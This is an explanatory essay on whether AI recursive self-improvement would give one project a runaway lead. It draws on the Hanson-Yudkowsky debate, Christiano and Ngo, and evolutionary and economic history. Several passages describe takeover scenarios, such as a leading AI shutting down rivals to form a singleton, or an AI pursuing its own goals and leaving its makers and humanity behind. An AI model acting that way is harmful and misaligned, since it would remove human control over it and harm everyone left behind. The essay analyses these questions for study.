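# Whether recursive self-improvement in AI would let a small group pull ahead of everyone else

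## The question and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement in AI means AI systems doing the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research better. It can be partial, with people still choosing the projects and checking the results, or it can run without them. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this process makes AI progress much faster than before. The first group to enter such a period would have better AI systems for research than anyone else, at least for a while. Economists and AI theorists have argued since 2008 about whether that group would leave the rest of the world behind or others would keep up by buying, copying or stealing its advances.

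The argument draws on an economic puzzle in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If knowledge has increasing returns, so that what a society already knows helps it to find out more, the country with the most knowledge should draw further ahead of the runner-up every year. Yet countries that are behind often grow faster. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. His explanation is that discoveries soon cross borders, and a country that is behind can import them for less than others spent making them.

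Hominids, the line of apes that led to humans, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because useful mutations in one species did not reach the gene pool of the other. If genes had spread between the two as inventions spread between countries, hominids would not have pulled far ahead, no matter how strongly each gain in intelligence encouraged the next. A runaway lead therefore requires gains that compound and that stay with whoever made them.

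### Good's argument

The idea that machines might improve themselves past human control is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline that traces the idea of rapid machine takeover to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, was describing an intelligence explosion by 1959. He published the widely quoted version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965.

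Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

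He thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because each round of redesign might yield less than the one before until progress levelled off. Yudkowsky treats this as a question about return on investment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how long each round of redesign took as well as how much it yielded.

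For AI, the counterpart of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If an AI's gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it does on itself, reinvesting them adds almost nothing and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, the world economy keeps growing much as it does now, but AI makes it grow faster. An explosion in Good's sense needs k well above 1 and short cycles, for example when an AI can rewrite its software or obtain more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

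Yudkowsky also thought Good had set the requirement for starting the process too high, because a machine that was very good at computer science could start it even if it was poor at, say, persuading people. But Good's steps do not determine how many such machines there would be or who would own them.

### Fast and local are different things

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period when AI capability rises steeply. In a local takeoff, one project gains most of the advance; in a global takeoff, many projects share it by trading or copying. The terms "local" and "global" don't refer to speed. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and Yudkowsky's main opponent, has modelled an economy in which computers run software copies of scanned human brains. He concluded that world output would double in between a month and a year. That growth would be extremely fast, but it would be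 spread across a whole economy.

A local takeoff could be fairly slow. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would hold just as well if the takeoff took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that projects had kept secrets for that long before.

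Later accounts often conflate speed and locality. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* associates a fast takeoff with a single actor in full control, and a slow one with many states and companies competing and nobody in charge. AI researcher Paul Christiano, the gradualist in that essay, predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His forecast bears on how much warning people would get but leaves open who would own the output.

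Faster AI progress can still widen a leader's advantage, even if followers stay the same amount of time behind. A follower's lag is the time it needs to reach a level the leader has already reached, and the capability gap is the difference between them at one moment. Suppose a follower's lag stays at seven days. If the leader's capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1% ahead. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable as the follower.

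### Two extreme scenarios

Yudkowsky described purely local and purely global takeoff as opposite ends of several scales. One scale is how easily improvements transfer between AIs. At the local end, developers build their AIs so differently that a change to one is useless to another, and it is easier for an AI to relearn something from raw data than to take over what a different AI has learned. At the global end, successful techniques have replaced most alternatives, and the surviving systems are similar enough to share code and algorithms freely.

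In the local scenario, leading projects publish little, either to protect a competitive advantage, as hedge funds do when they hide their trading methods, or because they fear the consequences, as the physicist Leo Szilard did when he delayed telling the world about nuclear chain reactions. In the global scenario, secrecy is unprofitable because a developer earns far more by selling an innovation to many AIs than by using it alone. Yudkowsky compares this to Stephen King selling his novels instead of keeping them to himself.

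The number of projects matters too. If there are only a few, one of them can find something the others don't have. When there are very many, most of the improvement in any single AI comes from outside it, through the market or published research, and no part of the system can take off by itself.

The two scenarios differ most in their returns on reinvestment. In the local scenario, the leader passes k = 1 because of a basic algorithmic discovery it has not shared, and its abilities jump again late in the process. A rival seven days behind is then far less capable, and the leader can shut it down or restrict its growth. The result is a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making power at the top. In the global scenario, nobody solves 90% of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88% of it, and those behind catch up by using knowledge that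 is easy to acquire, as China did.

The last issue is whether the leading AI could spread over more and more hardware and still act as one system with one set of goals. Slow internal communication may force it to split into parts that pursue their own goals.

These conditions need not occur together, as Yudkowsky noted. For example, a handful of secretive companies could build nearly identical systems, and a rival could then immediately use anything that leaked.

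Yudkowsky expected something close to the local extreme, mainly because he thought the returns would be large enough to outweigh everything else. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no runner-up would happen to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. The argument is sound for returns of that size, but the forecast then depends on an estimate of returns, which the same report presents as an open problem. His lesser reason was that the AI designs of the time were varied and incompatible. Hanson had argued that the variety would shrink, and open-source chess programs had improved faster once their programmers could share algorithms. Yudkowsky wrote that together these had shifted him significantly, to thinking the shared scenario "not completely unthinkable". He added that the two outcomes might lie close enough together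 for policy to decide between them.

### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's two scenarios came out of his argument with Hanson in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

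The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be different because it could use its output to improve itself far more quickly than Engelbart's team could.

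The two agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead grows when past wins make further wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors follow common standards, or when they need supplies from each other. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own, but they differed over how much each factor would matter for AI. When Hanson concluded his side in December, he named locality as "the real sticking point". He could imagine the AI sector as a whole growing very quickly, but not one project getting far ahead of the others, unless a few powerful design ideas mattered much more than the mass of accumulated detail.

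Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI, hand-coded rather than copied from a brain, would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%, according to the AI writer Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume. Neither figure is an estimate for local takeoff in general, which could come with plenty of warning. According to a chronology on the forum LessWrong, the two men debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

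Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI, and Astral Codex Ten considers his position less relevant now that machine learning has advanced so much faster. That progress counts against his forecast of which technology would come first, but that mistake doesn't undermine his argument against one project pulling away, which concerned any community of AI developers.

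### Who the small group might be

UberTool was a company. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of the story from Hanson's book, in which the group is one AI system and the small team that supports it. They start with resources that are tiny on a world scale and become stronger than the rest of the world economy within days to months. Hanson thought this read like the plot of a comic book. The group could also be a state that runs the leading project itself or commandeers a company's. Or it could be a few people inside a company or government, if they alone directed its AI systems and their colleagues could not check them.

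The group might also contain no people. Yudkowsky usually had in mind a single AI acting on its own goals, with its makers among those left behind. He saw a similar danger in a global takeoff, where AIs might keep pace with one another while humanity fell behind, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. He likened people in that scenario to a poor country closed to foreign investment. Hanson replied that AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that turning on humans would put those institutions at risk.

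### What goes into a modern model

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about an AI program that might rewrite its own source code. Today's leading models instead consist of a fairly short program, written by people, and an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which determine what the program does with its input. The weights start out random and are set by training. The training software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of words. In further rounds, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, and the software reinforces whatever led to success.

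To build an AI model, a developer needs research ideas, data and compute. The research ideas cover how to arrange the network, which data to choose and how to run the training. Some fit on a page, while others are know-how gained from failed training runs. Compute means the chips used to train models, run them and test new ideas, along with the buildings and electricity those chips need. Training produces the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Developers usually add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure.

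Ideas and model weights spread between AI developers more easily than compute does. An idea can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs. Anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them and, with enough chips, run the model. Some developers let everybody download the weights, and such models are called open-weight. A rival that can only query a model may still train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. An advance that reaches another developer by any of these routes and improves its systems is a spillover. Chips can't be copied the way files can, so a follower has to make, buy or rent its own.

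Recursive self-improvement looks much like the work of a human research team. The AI proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs the experiment and helps train a successor. Each round takes compute and time, and a large training run can last months. The change that made the successor better may be a few lines of code.

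## Why one line of apes pulled away from the others

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago. Today there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do. Nobody knows of another case in which one kind of mind left its closest relatives so far behind, and both sides of the argument about AI have used the human case as evidence.

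In Yudkowsky's account, some early improvement in hominid brains made further improvements more valuable. A better memory, for instance, is more useful to an animal that already has a few words than to one that has none. As hominids did more with their brains, competition among them also depended more on brains, so natural selection favoured better brains more strongly. Viruses can in theory carry genes between species, but Yudkowsky estimates that about zero passed between hominids and chimpanzees, so chimpanzees did not get the hominids' improvements and the gap compounded.

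He presents the feedback between brains and selection as speculation. Most of his evidence supports a weaker claim, that improvements to the hominid brain did not become steeply harder to find.

### The missing near-equals

Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second stretch should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky acknowledges that these are three named points in the fossil record and that the two stretches may not cover equal amounts of progress. He adds that brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the period.

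If returns had diminished sharply, he argues, the leading species would have found each advance harder than the last, and the species behind it, still making the easy early advances, would have closed in. If full grammar had been much harder to evolve than a protolanguage of words without syntax, chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the time hominids took to get from protolanguage to grammar, but they didn't. Poison shows the pattern he would expect from diminishing returns. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has a poison so much better than the rest that it dominates that niche.

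He also argues from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone and needs about 875 generations to do so. A mutation with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and needs about 8,750. If later improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, they would have spread so slowly and so rarely that brain evolution would nearly have stopped. Brain evolution continued, so individual improvements must have kept bringing large enough advantages to sustain it.

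These mutations spread because they led to more offspring, however, and the number of extra offspring need not match the gain in intelligence. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in intelligence can lead to many more offspring, so each mutation could add less intelligence than the last without evolution slowing down. Yudkowsky accepts this for sexual selection but doubts that it explains the whole record.

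The evidence fits poorly with steeply falling returns, but it doesn't show that returns were rising. Yudkowsky notes that selection on hominid brains almost certainly grew stronger over time, and this alone could explain their faster growth, even if each mutation contributed no more than the last.

### What evolution selected for

The best-known reply comes from Christiano (2018), who argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself. On this view, somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already change the world a great deal. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

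Chimpanzees look like a counterexample because their brains have much the same anatomy as ours at about a third of the size, yet they have produced far less than a third of our technology. Christiano answers that natural selection was not favouring the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's number of offspring depends very little on designing tools, doing science or adding to shared knowledge, and selection can't favour a skill for its value to descendants a thousand generations later. Much of the benefit of human intelligence also goes to groups, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology might therefore have gone unselected for millions of years. When selection did shift towards such skills, they improved quickly. AI developers want useful systems at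 every stage, so he expects AI's usefulness to grow much more steadily.

If he is right, the argument from poisonous species is much weaker. Chimpanzees would have failed to catch up regardless of the returns on better brains, because they weren't under the same selection pressure.

His reply works less well for differences among people. John von Neumann's brain was not much larger than the average person's, yet he was far better at mathematics and technology. When a reader of the essay raised this, Christiano agreed that his argument was a bit weaker there, because selection on humans has come closer to selecting for technical ability.

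The AI researcher Richard Ngo split the reply into two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs.

Ngo first asked why other animals have so little culture. He gave 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not favour cultural skills directly. Speech is useless without a listener, and speakers may lie. Yet altruism in animals has overcome similar obstacles, for example by starting among relatives. He gave 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals with weaker general abilities to acquire. The remaining 40% went to the idea that culture is worth little to an animal until its other abilities are good enough, in which case a sudden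 rise would be normal. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten rounds of copying before somebody gets it wrong. A small improvement, to 95%, doubles that to about twenty. A reader objected that the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly, because skills differ in difficulty and a species may be able to pass on fishing long before house-building. Ngo thought this a good point.

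On the second question, he argued that researchers can overlook a good idea for years. Much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Training software now sets most of the details of an AI system, so researchers may not understand their own systems well enough to see what is missing. They may also train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader ability follows, which would be as indirect as evolution's route. If an overlooked idea turns up late, when compute is much cheaper, it could produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

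One reader multiplied Ngo's figures and concluded that if Christiano's reply needs both answers to be yes, it has about a 15% chance of being right, so Ngo should have moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo had moved only slightly. He explained that he grew less confident with each further level of sub-question that the argument was about the right thing, and that by then it left out most of the relevant considerations.

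Another reader thought the two questions missed the point, because Christiano had claimed only that evolution did not select for culture, not that it was bad at finding it. Someone who studies physics for years and then quickly learns abstract algebra makes a sudden leap in algebra because they had not been studying it before, not because they had tried and failed. To undermine Christiano's argument, Ngo would have to show that developers select for something other than capable systems.

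That seems right for the industry as a whole. Companies sold AI systems for writing and programming well before those systems could do every part of either job, much as Christiano expected. But Ngo's point about neglected ideas still holds, because developers can want a more useful system and still miss the change that would produce it. The size of such jumps also affects who gets ahead, because when progress comes in small steps, rivals have something to copy at every stage.

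### Learning from other people

Christiano and Ngo both gave culture a large role in explaining why humans pulled away from other apes. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich give it the central role. They argue that people surpass other apes more in their ability to learn from each other than in individual intelligence, and that this lets knowledge accumulate over generations. Learners imitate whoever is most skilled. Most do a little worse than the person they imitate, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next learners imitate those few. Over many generations, this can produce a bow or a seagoing canoe that no single person could have invented.

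Population size then matters as well as brains. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009) that if useful inventions are rare, a small, isolated society will make few of them and may lose complex techniques through bad luck or incomplete teaching. A large population has more inventors and is less likely to lose a technique by chance.

If the cultural account is right, young children should be much better than apes at learning from others before they are much better at anything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had not learned to read or gone to school. All three groups did the same 16 tasks, which took each participant three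 to five hours over several days. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward after the experimenter moved it, judging which of two quantities was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution they had just watched, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

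The social result may partly reflect the set-up, since a human tested every subject and so only the children were dealing with their own species. The physical result is also weaker than it looks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of the apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do well on such tests too. Tests that barely separate monkeys from apes may be too coarse to pick up a real difference in reasoning between apes and children. A comparison at the age of two and a half also can't rule out differences that appear as the human brain matures. The experiment does show that children are already unusually good at learning from people at an age when their other advantages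 are hard to detect.

### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania across a land bridge from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas covered the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people known at the time, with about 24 kinds of item. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more.

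Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians lost skills their ancestors had because they were isolated. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Warm clothing probably disappeared too, since people seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Stone tools, which are simpler to make, kept improving slightly.

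Henrich's explanation needs no difference in intelligence. His model has a pool of N learners, each with some level of skill, z, at a task such as making nets. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copier falls short by an amount α, but results scatter around that with a spread β, so that now and then somebody surpasses the original. The average skill then changes in each round by

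Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from imitating the best person available, which rises with N because the best of a thousand people is likely to be more skilled than the best of ten. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577).

A population needs about 1,670 learners to maintain a difficult skill with α = 8 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration. With 4,000 learners in contact with one another, average skill rises by 0.87 a round. With 800, it falls by 0.74. An easier skill, with α = 5, improves in both populations. Isolation should therefore cause a population to lose difficult techniques but keep simple ones, as seems to have happened in Tasmania. Henrich got the figure of 800 learners from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians by excluding children, older people and one of the sexes, since men and women did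 different work.

Critics have questioned both the facts and the explanation. Henrich's evidence includes fish bones, which disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. The archaeologist Bassett proposed that these came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, that the other losses would still need explaining, and that islanders who never took up fishing would be just as puzzling. Other archaeologists had suggested that fishing and warm clothing were not worth the effort in Tasmania's climate. Henrich countered with the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder. They lived on similar animals but had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and bark canoes. There were at least twice as many of them, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

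Archaeologists who reject Henrich's account argue more broadly that population size explains little elsewhere. In their view, the toolkits of recent hunter-gatherers depend more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. Premo, in *Effective Population Size and the Effects of Demography on Cultural Diversity* (2016), recommended strengthening tests of the population hypothesis instead of abandoning it. A head count can be the wrong measure, because the number of people who effectively contribute to a skill depends on how people pass it on.

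Henrich's model makes a demanding assumption here, that every learner on the island finds and copies the single best performer. He showed that the threshold stays the same if people copy their parents part of the time, although skills then grow or decay more slowly. But he had no measured values of α and β for any real tool, and Tasmania is a single case. It makes it plausible that a small, isolated group can lose skills, but it doesn't show how large a group has to be to keep them.

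Isolation hurt the small group in Tasmania but not the larger population across the strait. Unlike the Tasmanians, a secretive AI developer would not lose abilities through bad copying, because computers copy a model's weights exactly, which makes α and β both zero. It would still lack whatever outsiders discovered and kept to themselves.

### Neanderthals

Unlike chimpanzees, Neanderthals received some of our genes, and they passed some of their own to us. They lived in Europe and western Asia and had brains about as large as ours. Their line had split from ours more than half a million years ago. *Homo sapiens* interbred with them after spreading out of Africa, mostly between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa now inherit roughly 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, with slightly more in East Asia than in Europe. The average in African populations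 is about 0.3%. Early *Homo sapiens* had also passed genes to Neanderthals much earlier. By about 40,000 years ago, Neanderthals no longer existed as a separate population.

Researchers disagree about why *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* may have had better tools, or wider networks of contacts that helped groups through bad years. Neanderthals were also few, scattered and often inbred, and in computer simulations such populations can die out even if no rival is cleverer. Steady migration from a larger African population could have swamped them even if the two were equally able. Abrupt climate changes and diseases brought by the newcomers may have contributed, and interbreeding absorbed some Neanderthals into the population that replaced them.

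If *Homo sapiens* outlasted the Neanderthals because of better technology or social organisation, then a follower can lose even when some of the leader's advantages reach it. A little interbreeding moved some genes across, but it could not transfer a whole way of life. If the cause was population size, the case is only weak evidence about returns on intelligence. Either way, the exchange also benefited *Homo sapiens*, which kept some useful Neanderthal gene variants, including some that affect the immune system, while selection removed many harmful ones.

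The extinction of the Neanderthals also weakens Yudkowsky's argument from poisonous species. Fifty thousand years ago, several kinds of human were alive, including Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and at least one small-brained species on an Indonesian island. *Homo sapiens* has no near-equal today because the others died out, and it may have displaced them. Poisonous species rarely displace one another, since a snake loses nothing when a frog becomes more toxic. But human species hunted much of the same game in the same places, so one of them could have ended up alone even if further improvements to the brain brought sharply diminishing returns.

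### Barrier, loop and threshold

The ape story combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: advances did not spread to rivals, each advance helped bring about the next, and at some point a small change caused a very large one.

The evidence for a barrier between humans and chimpanzees is strong. Genes did not cross it, and neither did most knowledge, although nothing hid human technology from the chimpanzees. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people but still did badly at the social tasks. They stayed behind because their ability to learn from others was limited, not because humans kept secrets. The barrier between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals was only partial.

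The case for a feedback loop is stronger in culture than in brains. More knowledge can support more people, who then find and preserve more of it. A loop is plausible for brains too, but the fossil record fits equally well with constant returns and selection that grew stronger.

The threshold is the most disputed of the three. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), placed it at the point where individuals began to pass on what they learned. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in AI's general ability that existing safety methods can't keep up with. In most animals, he argued, what an individual learns dies with it. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while evolution adjusts the genes once a generation. If even one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their successors, culture advances about 100,000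 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so Pope saw no reason to expect the same kind of leap in AI.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disagreed with this history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Animals pass on a good deal without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same movement. Kulveit took this as evidence of a large capacity for imitation long before humans. If passing on more learning were enough, it is odd that monkeys did not advance as humans did.

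Kulveit suggested that culture may have started to evolve once habits and ideas spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. Cultural evolution could then have led to the use of fire, language and trade far more quickly than genetic change could. A reader objected that animals have no way to pass on general knowledge of the world without symbolic language. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the sort of innovation that might appear abruptly.

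To show how capacity differs from content, he imagined a world in which an ancestor who exactly repeats one particular 128-bit string gains a 50% fitness advantage. Many animals in that world could remember the string, but none would gain the advantage until one of them came upon the string. Pope would then be wrong about the cause, and a sudden leap in AI would remain possible.

Studying modern people can't settle the matter, because roughly ten thousand generations of living with culture have changed them. Kulveit compares relying on their traits to explaining the origin of chihuahuas by some special loyalty in their wolf ancestors. The timing also fits poorly with a single sharp threshold. As another reader of his post noted, *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and for most of that time lived by hunting and gathering, with slowly improving tools. Farming began only about 12,000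 years ago.

Kulveit concluded that we know too little about how human culture took off to draw firm conclusions from it for or against sudden jumps in AI. But whether hominids' gains came suddenly or over hundreds of thousands of years, chimpanzees faced the same barrier, because they could not inherit those gains or learn most of them.

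## Why farming and industry spread more widely

Farming and industry transformed human life, but many peoples survived both changes, whereas only one human species survived the rise of *Homo sapiens*. Hanson based a forecast on this contrast in *Outside View of Singularity*, published in June 2008, some months before his main exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that each time a faster kind of growth began, its pioneers gained less of an advantage over everyone else than the previous pioneers had. If that pattern continued, he argued, the next change would bring "only a moderate amount of inequality", and no AI in a basement would take over the world.

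The title refers to a distinction the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew between the inside view and the outside view. People can forecast from the details of the case at hand, which is the inside view, or from how similar cases turned out, which is the outside view. Hanson thought people relied on the outside view far too little.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took his past cases from his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found long stretches of steady exponential growth, called growth modes, with fairly short transitions between them. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

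| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (largest size) | 600 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 860 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

Each mode grew roughly 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson estimated how much the pioneers of each mode had gained. At one or more points in human prehistory, a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive, and later migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. He estimated that after farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, 20 to 50% of the later population descended from the invading farmers and the rest from locals who had learned to farm in time to survive.

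For industry, he estimated that Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and that no more than half of the people alive today descend from them. He concluded that Western Europeans had increased their share by a factor of less than 2.5, although a rise from 18% to half is a factor of nearly 2.8.

Hanson suggested three reasons for the decline. One is that the economy now doubles in fewer human generations. At 25 years per generation, doubling took about 9,200 generations among hunters and 34 among farmers, and it now takes less than one. If rivals always adopted the new methods after a tenth of a doubling, the first hunters would have had 920 generations to outbreed them, and the first farmers only three or four.

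The second reason is that people got better at sharing information. Neighbours can copy a useful tool, whereas a useful gene spreads only as its carriers' descendants replace other animals. Hanson's third reason is that economies came to depend on each other over larger areas, and it is hard to displace a group that supplies what you need. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to its trading partners in the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

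Hanson thought the trends in sharing and interdependence were fairly robust, but he warned that the argument based on generations would change if generations themselves changed. That argument may not apply to AI at all, since a developer can train a new model in months and copy it in far less time.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he added that better ways of spreading innovations seemed to be the key to all three human transitions. His growth paper contains weak evidence for this in the case of industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. A network of specialists exchanging results may therefore have grown at the industrial rate long before the economy did.

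### How farming crossed Europe

Hanson made his estimate for farming before geneticists could read whole genomes from hundreds of ancient skeletons. Europe's foragers were genetically distinct from the farmers who arrived from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. A skeleton's DNA therefore shows how much of its ancestry came from each group. The farmers' share was above 75% across Neolithic Europe.

In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) estimated how often foragers learned to farm from farmers. They simulated farmers and foragers who moved about, had children and competed for food, with foragers able to learn farming from farmers nearby. They adjusted the rate of learning until the simulated ancestry matched that of 618 ancient Europeans. The best match was about 0.1% a year, meaning that at the frontier one farmer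 in a thousand converted one forager each year. This is an upper limit, because they attributed all the surviving forager ancestry to learning and none to intermarriage. At rates above 0.3%, farmer ancestry ended up below half across most of the simulated map.

Farming spread about a kilometre a year, almost entirely because farmers had children and moved to new land. Other people learning to farm added only around 0.5% to that speed.

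The farmers did not necessarily drive the foragers out. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, modelled the route along the Danube with genomes from 67 people. They estimated that the farmers' effective population was about five times the foragers' and that the two groups competed only to a limited extent. Farmers and foragers lived alongside each other for many generations, in some places for thousands of years, and mixed more over time.

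Hanson's estimate of 20 to 50% is therefore much too low for Europe, as is the "fifty-fifty split" he gave in his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky. His ranking still holds, since *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals even more completely, but the drop from the first transition to the second is smaller than he thought. The European evidence also counts against his second reason, because foragers could see fields and herds for centuries and few of them took up farming.

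Anatolia fits his account better. The foragers there adopted farming themselves, and their descendants carried it into Europe. Farming also began separately among several genetically distinct groups in the Fertile Crescent, so no single people had it to themselves even at the start.

### Britain's lead

Counting descendants is a poor way to measure who gained from industry, because rich industrial countries ended up with small families. A reader of Hanson's post also objected that what matters is inequality in power. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europeans had gained more in output than in population.

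Britain's income lead over its neighbours was modest. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the average Briton's income was about 40% above the Western European average in 1820, about 60% above it in 1870, and about 40% above it again by 1913. The United States overtook Britain in income in the early 1900s, roughly 120 years after the first steam-powered cotton mill, and by 1913 Germany was making more steel than Britain.

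Britain had tried to keep its methods at home. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and Parliament restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, memorized the designs and emigrated anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island.

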